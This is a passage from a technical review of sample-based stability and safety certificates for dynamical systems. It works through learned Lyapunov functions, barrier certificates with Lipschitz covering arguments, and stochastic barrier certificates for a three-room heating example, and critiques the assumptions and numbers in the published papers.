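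They illustrate this on a damped Van der Pol oscillator, ẍ + (x² + 1)ẋ + x = 0. The entries of M are polynomials of degree up to four, the initial states come from a disc of radius 2, and each trajectory lasts three seconds. They check the true contraction condition at 90,000 grid points in the square [−2, 2]². As the number of trajectories grows, the regions where the condition is violated shrink and move to the edge of the sampled region. About a fifth of the square lies outside the disc, and no training trajectory goes there because x² + ẋ² never increases in this system. Violations in the corners therefore reflect a lack of data and do not affect trajectories that start in the disc.

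In one six-variable system, the state moves downhill on a non-convex surface, and the metric has 588 coefficients (21 distinct matrix entries with 28 monomials each). The training problem is convex, so the scenario bound for convex programs applies, and it is about 16% for N = 4,000 and 99% confidence. Testing gave lower median upper limits of 5.85% with a separate test set and 8.02% with held-back training data.

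Each pair of trajectories tests the contraction condition in only one direction of displacement, but the condition must hold in every direction. The learned metric seldom met the full condition at the contraction rate used in training. At 99% of that rate, the median upper bound on its failure probability was 5.35%.

### From a probability to a stability statement

When the initial states are drawn uniformly from X, ε is a fraction of X's volume. Boffi and colleagues use this to derive a result for every trajectory that starts far enough inside X.

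1. A set of small volume cannot contain a large ball. With n state variables, the largest ball that fits in the violation set has radius at most r = (ε · vol(X) / vol(unit ball))^(1/n). Every initial state more than r from the edge of X therefore has a state about r away whose trajectory satisfies the inequality.
2. The two trajectories stay close. This step assumes incremental stability, which means that trajectories starting r apart are never more than b(r) apart, where b(r) goes to zero with r.
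3. Nearby states have similar values of V and V̇. Let B_V and B_q be upper bounds on the gradients of V and V̇. Then V̇ ≤ −λV + (B_q + λB_V) b(r) along the first trajectory.
4. Away from the equilibrium, the term −λV outweighs the error. If V(x) ≥ μ|x|², then for any η between 0 and 1, V̇ ≤ −(1 − η)λV at every state on these trajectories that lies farther from the equilibrium than

R = √[ b(r) (B_V + B_q/λ) / (ημ) ].

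So V decreases everywhere outside a ball of radius R, at a slightly lower rate than the one used in training. This guarantee has no violation probability, but it holds only with confidence 1 − β over the sampled data.

A simple example shows how small ε must be for the guarantee to be useful. Let the velocity be −x, let X be the unit ball, and let V = |x|². Then V̇ = −2V everywhere, so V is a Lyapunov function, but an engineer who has only samples knows just that the violation set fills at most a fraction ε of the volume. Here b(r) = r, μ = 1, B_V = 2 and B_q = 4. With λ = 2 and η = ½, the formula gives R = √(8r), where r = ε^(1/n). In two dimensions, ε = 0.01 gives r = 0.1 and R = 0.89. The guarantee covers only trajectories that start within 0.9 of the centre, so it applies to little more than a thin ring. To reduce R to 0.1, ε must be about 0.001 in one dimension, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ in two and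 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in six. Boffi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with n, and they consider this unavoidable without more structure.

Incremental stability is also a strong assumption to make about an unknown system. If the distance between trajectories shrinks to zero over time and X contains the equilibrium, then every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, because resting there is itself a trajectory. This proves convergence without a certificate. The theorem is therefore of little use for finding out whether a system is stable, but it does show that a V learned for a stable system decreases over most of the region, which is useful for building a controller around V.

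### Why the equilibrium causes trouble

At the equilibrium, V and V̇ are both zero, so V̇ + λV is also zero and cannot be below −γ. By continuity, the margin also cannot be met at states close to the equilibrium. In the example above with λ = 1, V̇ + V equals −|x|², so a margin of 0.01 is possible only at distances of 0.1 or more from the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts at distance 1 reaches distance 0.1 after 2.3 seconds. The faster the system converges, the sooner its trajectories make the training problem unsolvable. Reducing the margin postpones this but weakens the bound.

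The experiments do not impose the margin. For the pendulum, the training loss contains a decay rate of 0.01 and no constant term. The robot's controller leaves a small permanent error, so Boffi and colleagues relax the inequality to

V(x(k+1)) ≤ 0.945 V(x(k)) + 0.025.

Over many steps, this brings V down to about 0.025/0.055 = 0.45. Since V is at least |x|² by construction, the robot could remain as far as 0.67 from its standing position, although the controller's actual error is about 0.2. The theorem that requires a margin does not cover either certificate as trained, but the limits from test trajectories do not require a margin.

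### When a small violation set is harmless

*Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming incremental stability. The paper assumes that V̇ < −aV, for some rate a > 0, in most of the region D where V lies between two positive levels c₁ and c₂. In the rest of D, called the violation set, V may decrease more slowly or even increase.

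Their proof follows a trajectory through the violation set. Because V̇ changes gradually from one state to the next, a small ball around any state where V is rising lies entirely in the violation set. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube. If the system always moves at some minimum speed, the tube's volume grows steadily and would soon exceed that of a small violation set. The trajectory therefore has to leave the set before V has risen much, and V decreases on the way in and out by more than it rose.

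The theorem needs three conditions:

- V̇ stays below ac₁ throughout D,
- the velocity is not zero anywhere in D,
- each connected piece of the violation set has a volume below a threshold, which depends on the speed and on Lipschitz constants of f and of V's gradient.

Trajectories that start slightly below level c₂ then never rise above it, and they end up at most slightly above level c₁. There may be many violating pieces, since the threshold applies to each one separately.

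The condition on the velocity is essential because without it D could contain a second equilibrium. V̇ is zero at an equilibrium, so that point would lie in the violation set, and a trajectory that starts there stays there forever. The violation set around it could be far too small for any realistic sample to hit. Liu and colleagues must leave the origin out of D to satisfy the same condition.

In Liu and colleagues' worked example, trajectories spiral towards the origin except in a disc of radius 0.01, where some briefly move outwards. D is the ring between radius 0.7 and radius 1. The small disc has area 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, just below the threshold of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, so trajectories converge to a disc of radius just over 0.7. The threshold is 0.024% of the ring's area. To establish with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ that a fixed V has violations on no more than this share of the ring, an engineer would need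 to test about 48,000 uniformly drawn states and find no violation. Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative. It also depends on a Lipschitz constant of f, which samples alone do not provide.

They extend the result to convergence all the way to the origin by applying it to ever smaller rings. If the speed falls in proportion to the distance from the origin, the permitted violation volume is a fixed fraction of each ring. Uniform sampling cannot establish that violations stay within this limit in the inner rings, because too few samples land there. In six dimensions, for example, only one state in a million drawn from the unit ball lies within 0.1 of the origin.

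### Linear systems that switch between modes

Switched linear systems avoid the difficulty at the origin. At each step, such a system multiplies its state by one of m matrices, called modes, which may be applied in any sequence. Scaling the initial state scales the whole trajectory by the same factor, so behaviour on the unit sphere determines behaviour at every distance from the origin. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) uses this symmetry to get a stability bound from samples on the sphere alone. The method requires the number of modes, or an upper bound on it, but does not require observing which mode acts.

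They first warn that a small violation set does not by itself prove stability. In a system whose only mode multiplies the first coordinate by 0.14 and the second by 1.001 (their own example uses 1.35 instead of 1.001), |x|² increases in only 2.9% of directions. Almost every trajectory still diverges, because its second coordinate keeps growing and turns the state towards those directions.

The method looks for a quadratic function xᵀPx and the smallest c such that √(xᵀPx) grows by at most a factor of c in every sampled step. A scenario bound then limits the share of directions in which this fails. Since a direction may fail under just one of the m modes, Kenanian and colleagues multiply the violation probability by m. They then change coordinates so that the level sets of the quadratic function become spheres, which can enlarge the violating share further if P is badly conditioned.

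The last step uses the fact that a linear map takes a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images. If weighted averages of the directions that pass fill a ball of radius δ, then every mode maps that ball into a ball of radius c. By scaling, no mode stretches any state by more than c/δ in these coordinates, so the system is stable if c/δ < 1.

In the worst case, the violating directions form two opposite caps on the sphere. In two dimensions, if they take up a share s of the circle, δ = cos(πs/2). With c = 0.9 and s = 10%, the growth factor is at most 0.911, so the system is stable. In four dimensions, the same 10% gives δ = 0.805 and a bound of 1.12, which is too large to show whether the system is stable. For the diverging example, c = 1 outside the 2.9% of bad directions. The bound is 1.00102, just above the true growth factor of 1.001, so the method correctly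 gives no stability guarantee.

Kenanian and colleagues tested a system with four variables and six modes at 95% confidence. Its true growth factor is about 0.918. Their bound on this factor first fell below 1 with 5,820 samples, the largest number they tried. In 10,000 random test cases with other systems, the bound was valid 9,921 times, so the method is more conservative than its stated confidence requires.

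Berger and Wang (2022), in *Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"*, point out a gap in the published proof. The scenario bound requires a convex problem, and this one is not convex because c depends on the data. They repair the proof under the mild extra assumption that no mode is a diagonalisable matrix whose eigenvalues all have the same absolute value. This excludes a pure rotation, for example.

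The choice of function and samples also imposes limits. Some stable switched systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all modes, and *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) extends the approach to higher-degree polynomials. In *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers trace badly conditioned P matrices to uniform sampling and propose adapting the sampling distribution.

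### Disturbances and a real robot arm

Tens of thousands of trajectories usually have to come from a simulator, which will differ from the real machine. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) therefore require the inequality to hold for every trajectory that an adversary could produce by changing the velocity within set limits. The adversary may add a velocity up to a fixed size, which represents noise, or one up to a fixed multiple of the distance from the origin, which represents model error.

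Since a persistent disturbance can keep the system from settling exactly at the equilibrium, they relax the inequality to V̇ + ηV ≤ ν, where η is now the decay rate and ν a constant. V then has to fall only to about ν/η. The relaxation also removes the conflict at the equilibrium, as long as ν is at least as large as the training margin. If disturbed trajectories stay in a bounded region, the violation probability still falls as k/N, where N is the number of trajectories, but with a larger constant. Training is harder because the algorithm has to search for the worst disturbance around each trajectory.

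Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, learned a Lyapunov function for a UR5e, an industrial robot arm. Their collision-avoidance method requires the rate at which the arm's built-in controller corrects errors in joint velocity. Using 99 training trajectories from two joints, they learned a quadratic V with decay rate 5. Measurement noise made V̇ + 5V ≤ 0 unattainable, so they allowed the left side to be as high as 0.0274.

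On 499 new trajectories, they bounded the violation rate at 7.39% with 99% confidence. Their formula adds √(ln(1/0.01)/(2 × 499)), or 6.79%, to the observed rate, so they must have observed three violations. At the same confidence level, the exact binomial limit for three violations in 499 is about 2%.

The allowance of 0.0274 matters more. It lets V settle at 0.0274/5 = 0.0055, which for the learned V permits a velocity error of up to 0.36 in the worst direction. For comparison, the initial joint velocities in the training runs were between 0 and 1.

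In the collision-avoidance experiments, a parameter α limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle at a given distance. The theory requires α to be below the decay rate, so that the controller corrects its errors faster than the arm approaches the obstacle. The arm stayed out of the forbidden regions in every reported run with α between 0.5 and 4 and the allowance included, but entered them slightly with α at 10 or more and no allowance. The velocity commands in these runs differed from those in the 499 test trajectories, so the 7.39% does not bound the chance of a collision.

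## A motor's barrier certificate extended from samples to all states

If the barrier conditions hold with enough margin at the samples, an engineer can use a Lipschitz constant to show that they hold at every state, so the guarantee no longer includes a violation probability.

### From one sample to its neighbourhood

Let c be the rise in B that the certificate allows per step, and write the inequality on the dynamics as g(x) ≤ 0 with

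g(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x) − c.

Let L be a Lipschitz constant of g, so that g(x) and g(y) differ by at most L|x − y|. Suppose the inequality holds with margin γ at a sample xᵢ, meaning g(xᵢ) ≤ −γ. At any state x within distance γ/L of the sample,

g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ| ≤ −γ + γ = 0.

The inequality therefore holds within a ball of radius γ/L around each sample. If these balls cover the state space, the inequality holds everywhere.

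In the one-variable example from the first section, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x², B(x) = x² and the states run from −1.9 to 1.9. B stays constant at x = 0, so there is no margin there unless c is positive. With c = 0.01, g is at most −0.01 at every state. g is steepest at x = −1.9, where its slope is about 3.84, so we can take L = 3.85. Each sample then covers at least 0.01/3.85 ≈ 0.0026 on either side. Someone who knows L but not f can therefore prove that g ≤ 0 at every state by dividing the state space into 732 equal intervals and running the system for one step from the midpoint of each.

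Most of those 732 experiments are unnecessary. The margin is smallest near 0, where g is almost flat, but L must also bound the slope at the steep end of the interval. The slope stays below 0.125 within 0.08 of 0, so using 0.125 there instead of L lets the sample at 0 cover a distance of 0.08, thirty times as far. Dawson and colleagues describe this conservatism as a general drawback of Lipschitz arguments, which assume the worst possible variation between samples.

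A larger margin is useful only if L does not grow with it. Doubling B and c doubles the margin at every sample but also doubles L, so the radius γ/L stays the same.

### The version for random samples

When samples lie on a grid, the engineer knows how far any state can be from the nearest sample, but random samples can leave gaps. *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) handles these gaps by combining the Lipschitz constant with the scenario bound.

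They draw N random states, run the system for one step from each, and solve the scenario program. Its optimum μ is negative if the certificate satisfies all the sampled inequalities with a margin. By the scenario bound, with confidence 1 − β, a new random state has g(x) > μ with probability at most ε. Such a state can still satisfy the certificate's inequalities, since μ may be well below zero.

Let G(r) be the smallest probability, over all states in X, that a random draw lands within distance r of the state. For uniform draws from a square with side 1, this probability is smallest at the corners, where only a quarter of the disc of radius r lies inside the square, so G(r) = πr²/4 for r up to 1.

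Now suppose that g were greater than μ + Lr at some state y. Then g would be greater than μ at every state within r of y. A random draw lands among those states with probability at least G(r), which contradicts the scenario bound if G(r) > ε. So g is at most μ + Lr everywhere, for every r with G(r) > ε. Letting r shrink to the point where G(r) = ε gives

g(x) ≤ μ + L·G⁻¹(ε) at every state.

The engineer accepts the certificate if μ + L·G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0. The certificate then holds for all states with confidence 1 − β, and the conclusion no longer includes a violation probability.

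Samari and colleagues give the condition in this form. Rickard and colleagues restate it as μ ≤ L·G⁻¹(ε) in both the preprint and the journal version, which appears to be a sign error. Some certificates with a positive μ would pass the restated condition, even though a positive μ means that an inequality is already broken. A steeper g would also make it easier to pass.

The engineer can check the condition only after solving the scenario program. If the condition fails, the certificate may still be valid, and the engineer can try again with more samples or a different form of B. Each attempt carries its own risk β, so over ten attempts at 99% confidence, the probability of wrongly accepting a certificate could be up to 10%.

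In the random version, Samari and colleagues require the inequalities on the initial and unsafe sets to hold at every state in those sets. The grid version can also check these inequalities by sampling, provided L is large enough for both B and g.

### What 257,149 samples bought

One of the systems in Nejati and colleagues' paper is a DC motor with two state variables. Rickard and colleagues repeated the verification with the Lipschitz constants from that paper and compared it with their own method, which used a network with only 21 weights for the motor. The computing times differ between the two versions of Rickard and colleagues' paper.

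| | Nejati and colleagues | Rickard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 257,149 pairs of successive states | 1,000 trajectories |
| Time in the preprint | 748.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Time in the journal version | 307 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Result, with confidence 0.99 | The certificate is valid at every state | A new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most 1% |
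| Lipschitz constant | Required | Not required |

Rickard and colleagues point to the large savings in samples and time, but they also call the two guarantees complementary. If someone starts the motor 10,000 times from the sampling distribution, the trajectory result allows about 100 runs on average to break the certificate's conditions. The result of Nejati and colleagues allows none, even if the starting states come from a different distribution or someone deliberately picks the worst one.

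Even the direct test from the second section needs about 4.6 million safe runs to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of an unsafe run is at most one in a million. But the trajectory result holds however steep the dynamics are, while the result for all states depends on L.

The random version also needs many more samples than a regular grid to cover every state. Suppose the states form a square, the draws are uniform, and the scenario program has 20 variables, as in the earlier degree-four polynomial example. For 257,149 samples and 99% confidence, the exact scenario bound, which is tighter than the simple formula given earlier, gives ε = 0.000124. G⁻¹(ε) is then 1.26% of the side of the square. A regular grid of 3,249 states (57 by 57) puts every state within that distance of a sample. It would give an equally strong condition with about an eightieth of the data and without the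 confidence parameter β.

Even the random samples usually cover the square better than the bound assumes. With this many uniform draws, the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample is typically less than half a per cent of the side. An engineer can compute that distance and use it in place of G⁻¹(ε), because the covering argument works for any set of samples whose balls cover the space. The distance is easy to compute in two dimensions but hard in many.

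The scenario program needs so many samples partly because it chooses the certificate and judges it on the same data. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, add validation tests after the scenario program to reduce the number needed. Testing can help because, once B is fixed, a fresh set of samples is used to learn only one number, μ, the largest value of g on that set. About 37,000 fresh samples then give the same ε of 0.000124. The engineer still needs separate samples to find B.

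### Estimating a constant of an unknown system

If the gradient of B has length at most M_B and f has Lipschitz constant L_f, then g has Lipschitz constant at most

M_B (L_f + 1).

M_B can be computed because B is known, but L_f depends on the system's unknown dynamics. Physics sometimes gives an upper limit on L_f, for example when the largest possible forces and the sampling time are known. Otherwise the engineer has to estimate L_f from data. Rickard and colleagues did this for a four-variable system using a technique that Wood and Zhang published in 1996, which relies on extreme-value theory, the study of how the largest values in random samples are distributed.

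1. Draw pairs of nearby states at random, compute the slope |f(x) − f(y)|/|x − y| for each pair, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this with fresh pairs to obtain a list of largest slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the upper end of the fitted curve is the estimate of L_f.

No observed slope can exceed the true constant, so the largest one usually underestimates it. The fit extrapolates beyond the data, which works well if slopes close to the maximum appear often in the sample. It fails if the region where f is steepest is so small that no sampled pair lands there.

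In the one-variable example, suppose that f is as before except between 0.799 and 0.801, where it climbs to 1.6 at x = 0.8 and drops back. None of the 732 grid states lies in this interval, so the experiments give the same results as before, and any estimate based on them misses the spike. The engineer would accept the certificate, although the system goes directly from 0.8, a permitted initial state, to 1.6, which is unsafe. Doubling the estimated constant as a precaution would not help, because the slope in the spike is above 1,000, compared with at most 1.45 elsewhere. In a real machine, a mechanical stop or a switch in the controller could produce such a jump.

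The four-variable system has a related problem because its third equation contains the term 0.001√|x₁|, whose slope grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. If the state space includes states with x₁ = 0, the system has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the estimation procedure would still return a number. The comparison on this system did not depend on the exact value of that estimate, because even with 10¹⁹ samples the method of Nejati and colleagues reached a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰.

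When L is estimated, the guarantee is conditional on the estimate being at least as large as the true constant. As with the estimated constants in the second section, β does not cover the chance that the estimate is too low, which cannot be computed without further assumptions about f. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (2024) proves an upper bound on the constant for noisy systems, but the bound is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee that an estimate from a finite data set is large enough.

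### Barrier functions from expert demonstrations

The difficulty is smaller when the dynamics are known and only the certificate must be learned from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) considers a system whose velocity depends in a known way on its state and a control input. An expert, either a person or an existing controller, provides examples of safe states and the inputs used there.

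They learn a control barrier function h from these examples. As with Akella and Ames's function, safe states have h ≥ 0. At every state in the region of interest, some input must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h can then fall while it is positive but not once it reaches zero, so a controller that always chooses such inputs keeps the system safe.

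Robey and colleagues define their region as the union of small balls around the expert's states, so the samples cover it by construction. A covering argument for the whole state space would fail because experts visit only part of it. They then sample more states, which need no expert inputs, in a thin layer around the region and require h to be negative at these states. If h is negative throughout the layer, the part of the region where h ≥ 0 cannot extend beyond the expert's data.

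The covering argument now applies three times, with a separate margin each time. The numbers below are from a worked example with two state variables and α(h) = h.

| Condition at the samples | Margin | Radius of each ball | Largest slope allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is positive at expert states well inside the region | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
| h is negative at states in the layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 |
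| The rate of change of h, plus h, is positive under the expert's input | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 |

The last column is the margin divided by the radius. The third condition has the smallest ratio and is the only one that involves the dynamics. It applies the expert's input at each sample to all states in the surrounding ball, so demonstrations that steer firmly away from unsafe states make it easier to satisfy.

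The margins also require h to fall from 0.1 at the expert's states to −0.3 in the layer, which makes h steep if the distance between them is very short. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the first condition for expert states close to the layer. The resulting safe set is a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, inside the region of expert data, which runs from about 0.13 to 0.47.

They checked the slope limits by computing the length of the gradient at each sample. The proof needs the largest slope anywhere in the ball around each sample, and this gives only the slope at the centre. The difference may not matter here because the balls are small and the functions smooth, but the check is not quite a proof. A bound on how fast the gradients change would complete the proof.

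When h is a neural network, its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound tightly even if h is known. Robey and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so there is likely no efficient general method. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid upper bound for common activation functions, but usually a very loose one. The third condition also involves the gradient of h, and the only general method they knew for bounding the gradient's Lipschitz constant was sampling, which again means relying on an estimate. They also trained barrier functions for two simulated aircraft with six state variables in total, using 400 runs of a controller and, separately, flights that people steered through a video game interface.

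A follow-up, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), applies the same step to a system whose controller receives measured outputs. Its conditions can also vary with time, so the margin has to cover this variation as well as the distance to the nearest sample.

### Lipschitz limits built into training

A network whose Lipschitz constant is computed only after training may turn out to be far too steep for the grid. Dawson and colleagues similarly point out that checking a network after training does little to guide the training. In *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, Anand and Zamani (2023) combine the two stages by training one network as the barrier certificate and another as the controller while limiting the Lipschitz constants of both. Once the networks satisfy the conditions with a sufficient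 margin on a grid, the certificate is valid at every state without a separate verification step, provided that the constants for the system are correct.

The limits determine how large the margin must be. Let L_B and L_π be the limits for the certificate and the controller, and let L_x and L_u bound how fast the next state changes with the current state and with the input. The inequality on the dynamics then has Lipschitz constant at most

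L_B (L_x + L_u L_π + 1).

If both networks have limit 2 and both system constants are 1, this equals 8. On a grid where every state is within 0.01 of a sample, training must reach a margin of 0.08. Lower limits would reduce the required margin but would also make the certificate flatter, and it still has to rise from the initial set to the unsafe set.

Training can enforce L_B and L_π because the engineer controls the networks, but it cannot change L_x and L_u, which describe the unknown system. The verification claimed in the title therefore depends on values of L_x and L_u that must be obtained by other means.

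Later work keeps this structure and improves the training. Samari and colleagues report that Nadali and colleagues (2025) train with a mean-squared error, which gives smoother gradients and more stable convergence, and that Kashani and colleagues (2026) learn barrier functions for sets that the system never leaves. Both rely on grids and Lipschitz constants. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) addresses stability instead of safety, namely that two trajectories approach each other, up to an error that depends on the difference between their inputs.

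### Fewer samples and other assumptions

A single barrier certificate of a given form may not exist for the whole state space, or may have too little margin in part of it. Nejati and Zamani (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates*, 2023) divide the space adaptively and look for certificates of the same form in different regions. Their guarantee has confidence 1 because they use grid sampling. Aminzadeh and colleagues (2026) use physical principles to discard redundant samples; Samari and colleagues also cover their work.

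Other recent methods use knowledge of the system's structure instead of a Lipschitz constant. In a monotone system, as some chemical and transport systems are, raising the starting state never lowers any later state. The next states of two samples therefore bound the next state of every point between those samples. In the one-variable example, f increases for all states above −1, and it maps 1 to 0.75 and 1.2 to 0.96. Every state between 1 and 1.2 must then move to a state between 0.75 and 0.96, where B is at most 0.92. B is at least 1 between 1 and 1.2, so each of these steps lowers it.

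Alavi and colleagues (2025) build this idea into neural barrier certificates, which, according to Samari and colleagues, need far less data than Lipschitz methods. Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues (2025) use monotone functions that never increase along the recorded trajectories. Both approaches give guarantees without a confidence level. Monotonicity is still an assumption about an unknown system, but an engineer can often justify it from the physics, which is harder to do for a particular value of L.

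Knowing the form of the equations reduces the data needed even further. The usual textbook model of a DC motor is linear, and a few noise-free measurements can determine a linear system with two state variables. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) uses a single trajectory to find certificates and safe controllers for several systems, including a DC motor. For one two-variable example, Wooding and Lavaei report that an earlier scenario method with a Lipschitz constant needed about 60,000 samples, while theirs needs a trajectory of at least three time steps.

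For nonlinear systems, their method requires a quadratic certificate, whereas the earlier scenario method did not restrict the certificate's form. Their method also requires a list of functions that contains every term in the true dynamics. If the list omits a term, such as friction that acts only at low speed, the data no longer determine the system and the proof can be wrong, as it can when the Lipschitz constant used is too small.

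## Room temperatures under random noise: a stochastic barrier certificate

In the previous section, each state of the motor always led to the same next state. If random noise w enters at every step, the rule becomes x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), and two runs from the same state can end differently. A certificate then usually cannot rule out reaching an unsafe state, but it can prove a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) computes such a bound from samples when both f and the noise distribution are unknown. Its main example is a system of three connected rooms that must not overheat.

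### A barrier that may rise on average

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative and satisfies, for some λ > 1 and c ≥ 0,

- B(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state,
- B(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state,
- E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ B(x) + c at every state in X.

E stands for the expected value, the average over the noise. A single step may raise B by much more than c if other outcomes of the noise make up for it. Over a horizon of H steps, the safety probability is then at least

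1 − (1 + cH)/λ.

To see why, suppose we freeze the system as soon as it enters the unsafe set, so that B keeps its value from then on. The average of B over all possible runs starts at 1 or less and rises by at most c per step, so after H steps it is at most 1 + cH. Let p be the probability that a run has entered the unsafe set by then. B is at least λ in the runs that have entered and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least pλ. Therefore pλ ≤ 1 + cH, so p ≤ (1 + cH)/λ.

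The bound is often far below the true safety probability because the last step of the proof treats every safe run as if it ended with B = 0. The bound also weakens with every time step. The certificate for the three rooms has c = 0.627 and λ = 14.872, which gives a safety probability of at least 0.806 over three five-minute steps. After 23 steps, less than two hours, it no longer gives any guarantee.

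For longer horizons, Salamati and colleagues replace the third condition with E[B(f(x, w))] ≤ κB(x) + c, where κ is between 0 and 1. B then tends to fall where it is large, which improves the bound. But κ multiplies the unknown coefficients of B, which makes the problem nonconvex, so they try a finite list of values for κ and divide the permitted risk among those values.

### Three optimisation problems

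As before, the robust program minimises the largest violation μ, here over λ, c and the coefficients of a polynomial B. The engineer chooses ρ in advance, and one extra inequality, (1 + cH)/ρ ≤ λ + μ, makes the safety bound at least 1 − ρ when μ ≤ 0. Nobody can solve this program directly, because its constraints cover infinitely many states and include an expected value that depends on the unknown f and noise.

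A scenario program with N random states removes the first difficulty but still contains the expected values. It serves only as a stepping stone in the proof. The program that Salamati and colleagues actually solve replaces each expected value with an average. From every sampled state xᵢ, they run the system for one step N̂ times, with fresh noise each time, and impose

(average of B over the N̂ next states) + δ ≤ B(xᵢ) + c + μ.

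The allowance δ is there in case the average comes out lower than the true expected value.

The proof then works back from the solved program to the robust one. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, is meant to show that the solution also satisfies the program with true expected values, except with probability β_s. The covering argument of the previous section then extends the inequalities from the N states to all states if

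μ + L·G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0,

where ε is the scenario bound on the violation probability and G⁻¹(ε) is the radius that matches it. Salamati and colleagues allow a risk of 3β for this step instead of β, because the initial and unsafe sets have their own inequalities and the Lipschitz constant applies separately in three regions. The total confidence is 1 − 3β − β_s.

The final statement therefore involves three probabilities, each about a different random event.

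| Probability | What is random | Value for the three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety probability | The noise during a future run | At least 0.80 |
| 3β | The choice of sampled states | 0.005 |
| β_s | The noise behind the averages | 0.005 |

The two risks add up to 1%, so the confidence is 0.99. This 1% is the risk that the data were unlucky, in which case the safety probability could be anything and would be the same for every later run of the system. It therefore does not combine with the 20% chance of an unsafe run into a single failure rate.

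### Six million states, 400 runs from each

Each room's temperature lies between 17 and 30 °C. The rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, and the system is unsafe if any room reaches 29 °C within three steps. The noise in each room is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, but the method does not use this information. B is a quadratic polynomial with ten coefficients, so the program has 13 variables in total.

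1. Salamati and colleagues choose δ = 0.05 and assume that B has a variance of at most 0.005 after one step. Chebyshev's inequality then requires 0.005/(0.05² × 0.005) = 400 runs per state.
2. They draw N = 6 million states, which makes 2.4 billion transitions. With β = 0.005/3, the scenario bound gives ε = 4.36 × 10⁻⁶.
3. At a corner of the state space, only an eighth of a ball lies inside. For this eighth to fill a share ε of the space, the ball needs a radius of 16.09 × ε^(1/3), or 0.263 °C.
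4. With L = 1.5, the inequalities need a margin of 0.394.
5. The program returns μ = −0.46. The sum is −0.066, so the certificate passes.

The extreme-value method described in the previous section gives L = 1.5 from data. According to the published coefficients, B changes by 4.7 per degree at the hottest corner, so 1.5 is too low for the inequalities on B itself. With L = 4.7, the sum in the last step would be +0.78 and the certificate would fail.

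The result can be repaired because those inequalities do not involve f and can be checked without L. On the initial set, B is at most 0.56, well below 1. Wherever a room is at 29 °C or more, B is at least 15.3, which is above λ. Only the inequality on the dynamics needs L, and under the equations that Salamati and colleagues used to generate the data, its slope is at most about 0.7, so 1.5 is more than enough.

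The example also violates the theorem's assumption that the state never leaves X. The simulated rooms have no heater and the outside temperature is 10 °C, so a room at 17 °C loses about a third of a degree in the first step and leaves X. If we count a run as finished when it leaves X, the proof still bounds the probability of overheating before then, because this B is positive at every temperature. However, Salamati and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the rooms between 17 and 29 °C. The certificate covers only the upper limit, and rooms that start at 17 °C break the lower one almost immediately.

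### How good a bound of 0.80 is

The true probability of staying below 29 °C is practically 1, because the warmest permitted start is 11 degrees below the limit, the rooms only cool, and the noise is a hundredth of a degree. The figure of 0.80 comes from choosing ρ = 0.2.

With the model known, Salamati and colleagues obtain c = 0.9767 and λ = 31.51, which gives a safety probability of 0.875. They attribute the drop from 0.875 to 0.80 to the lack of a model, and the remaining conservatism to the fixed form of B. But a quadratic B can prove a much higher probability. One third of the sum of (Tᵢ − 17)² over the three rooms is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 48 on the unsafe set, and its expected rise is at most 0.14 per step, so it proves a safety probability of 0.97. The program probably misses such functions because it minimises μ, which favours wide margins rather than a high safety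 probability.

The direct test from the second section needs only 21 safe runs here to establish a safety probability of at least 0.80 with 99% confidence, since 0.8²¹ is less than 0.01. Those runs use 63 transitions, while the certificate needs 2.4 billion. Collecting the data in a real building would take a little over five hours for the direct test and more than 22,000 years for the certificate, so the certificate method depends on a fast simulator.

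But the 21 runs bound the safety probability only for a randomly drawn initial state, so up to a fifth of the draws could lead to certain failure. The certificate's bound of 0.80 holds for every initial state.

Heat flows from warm rooms to cool ones, so a warmer start never makes any room cooler later. The system is therefore monotone, in the sense used in the previous section, and the worst start for overheating is 18 °C in all three rooms. If the engineer starts all 21 runs there, the result covers every initial state.

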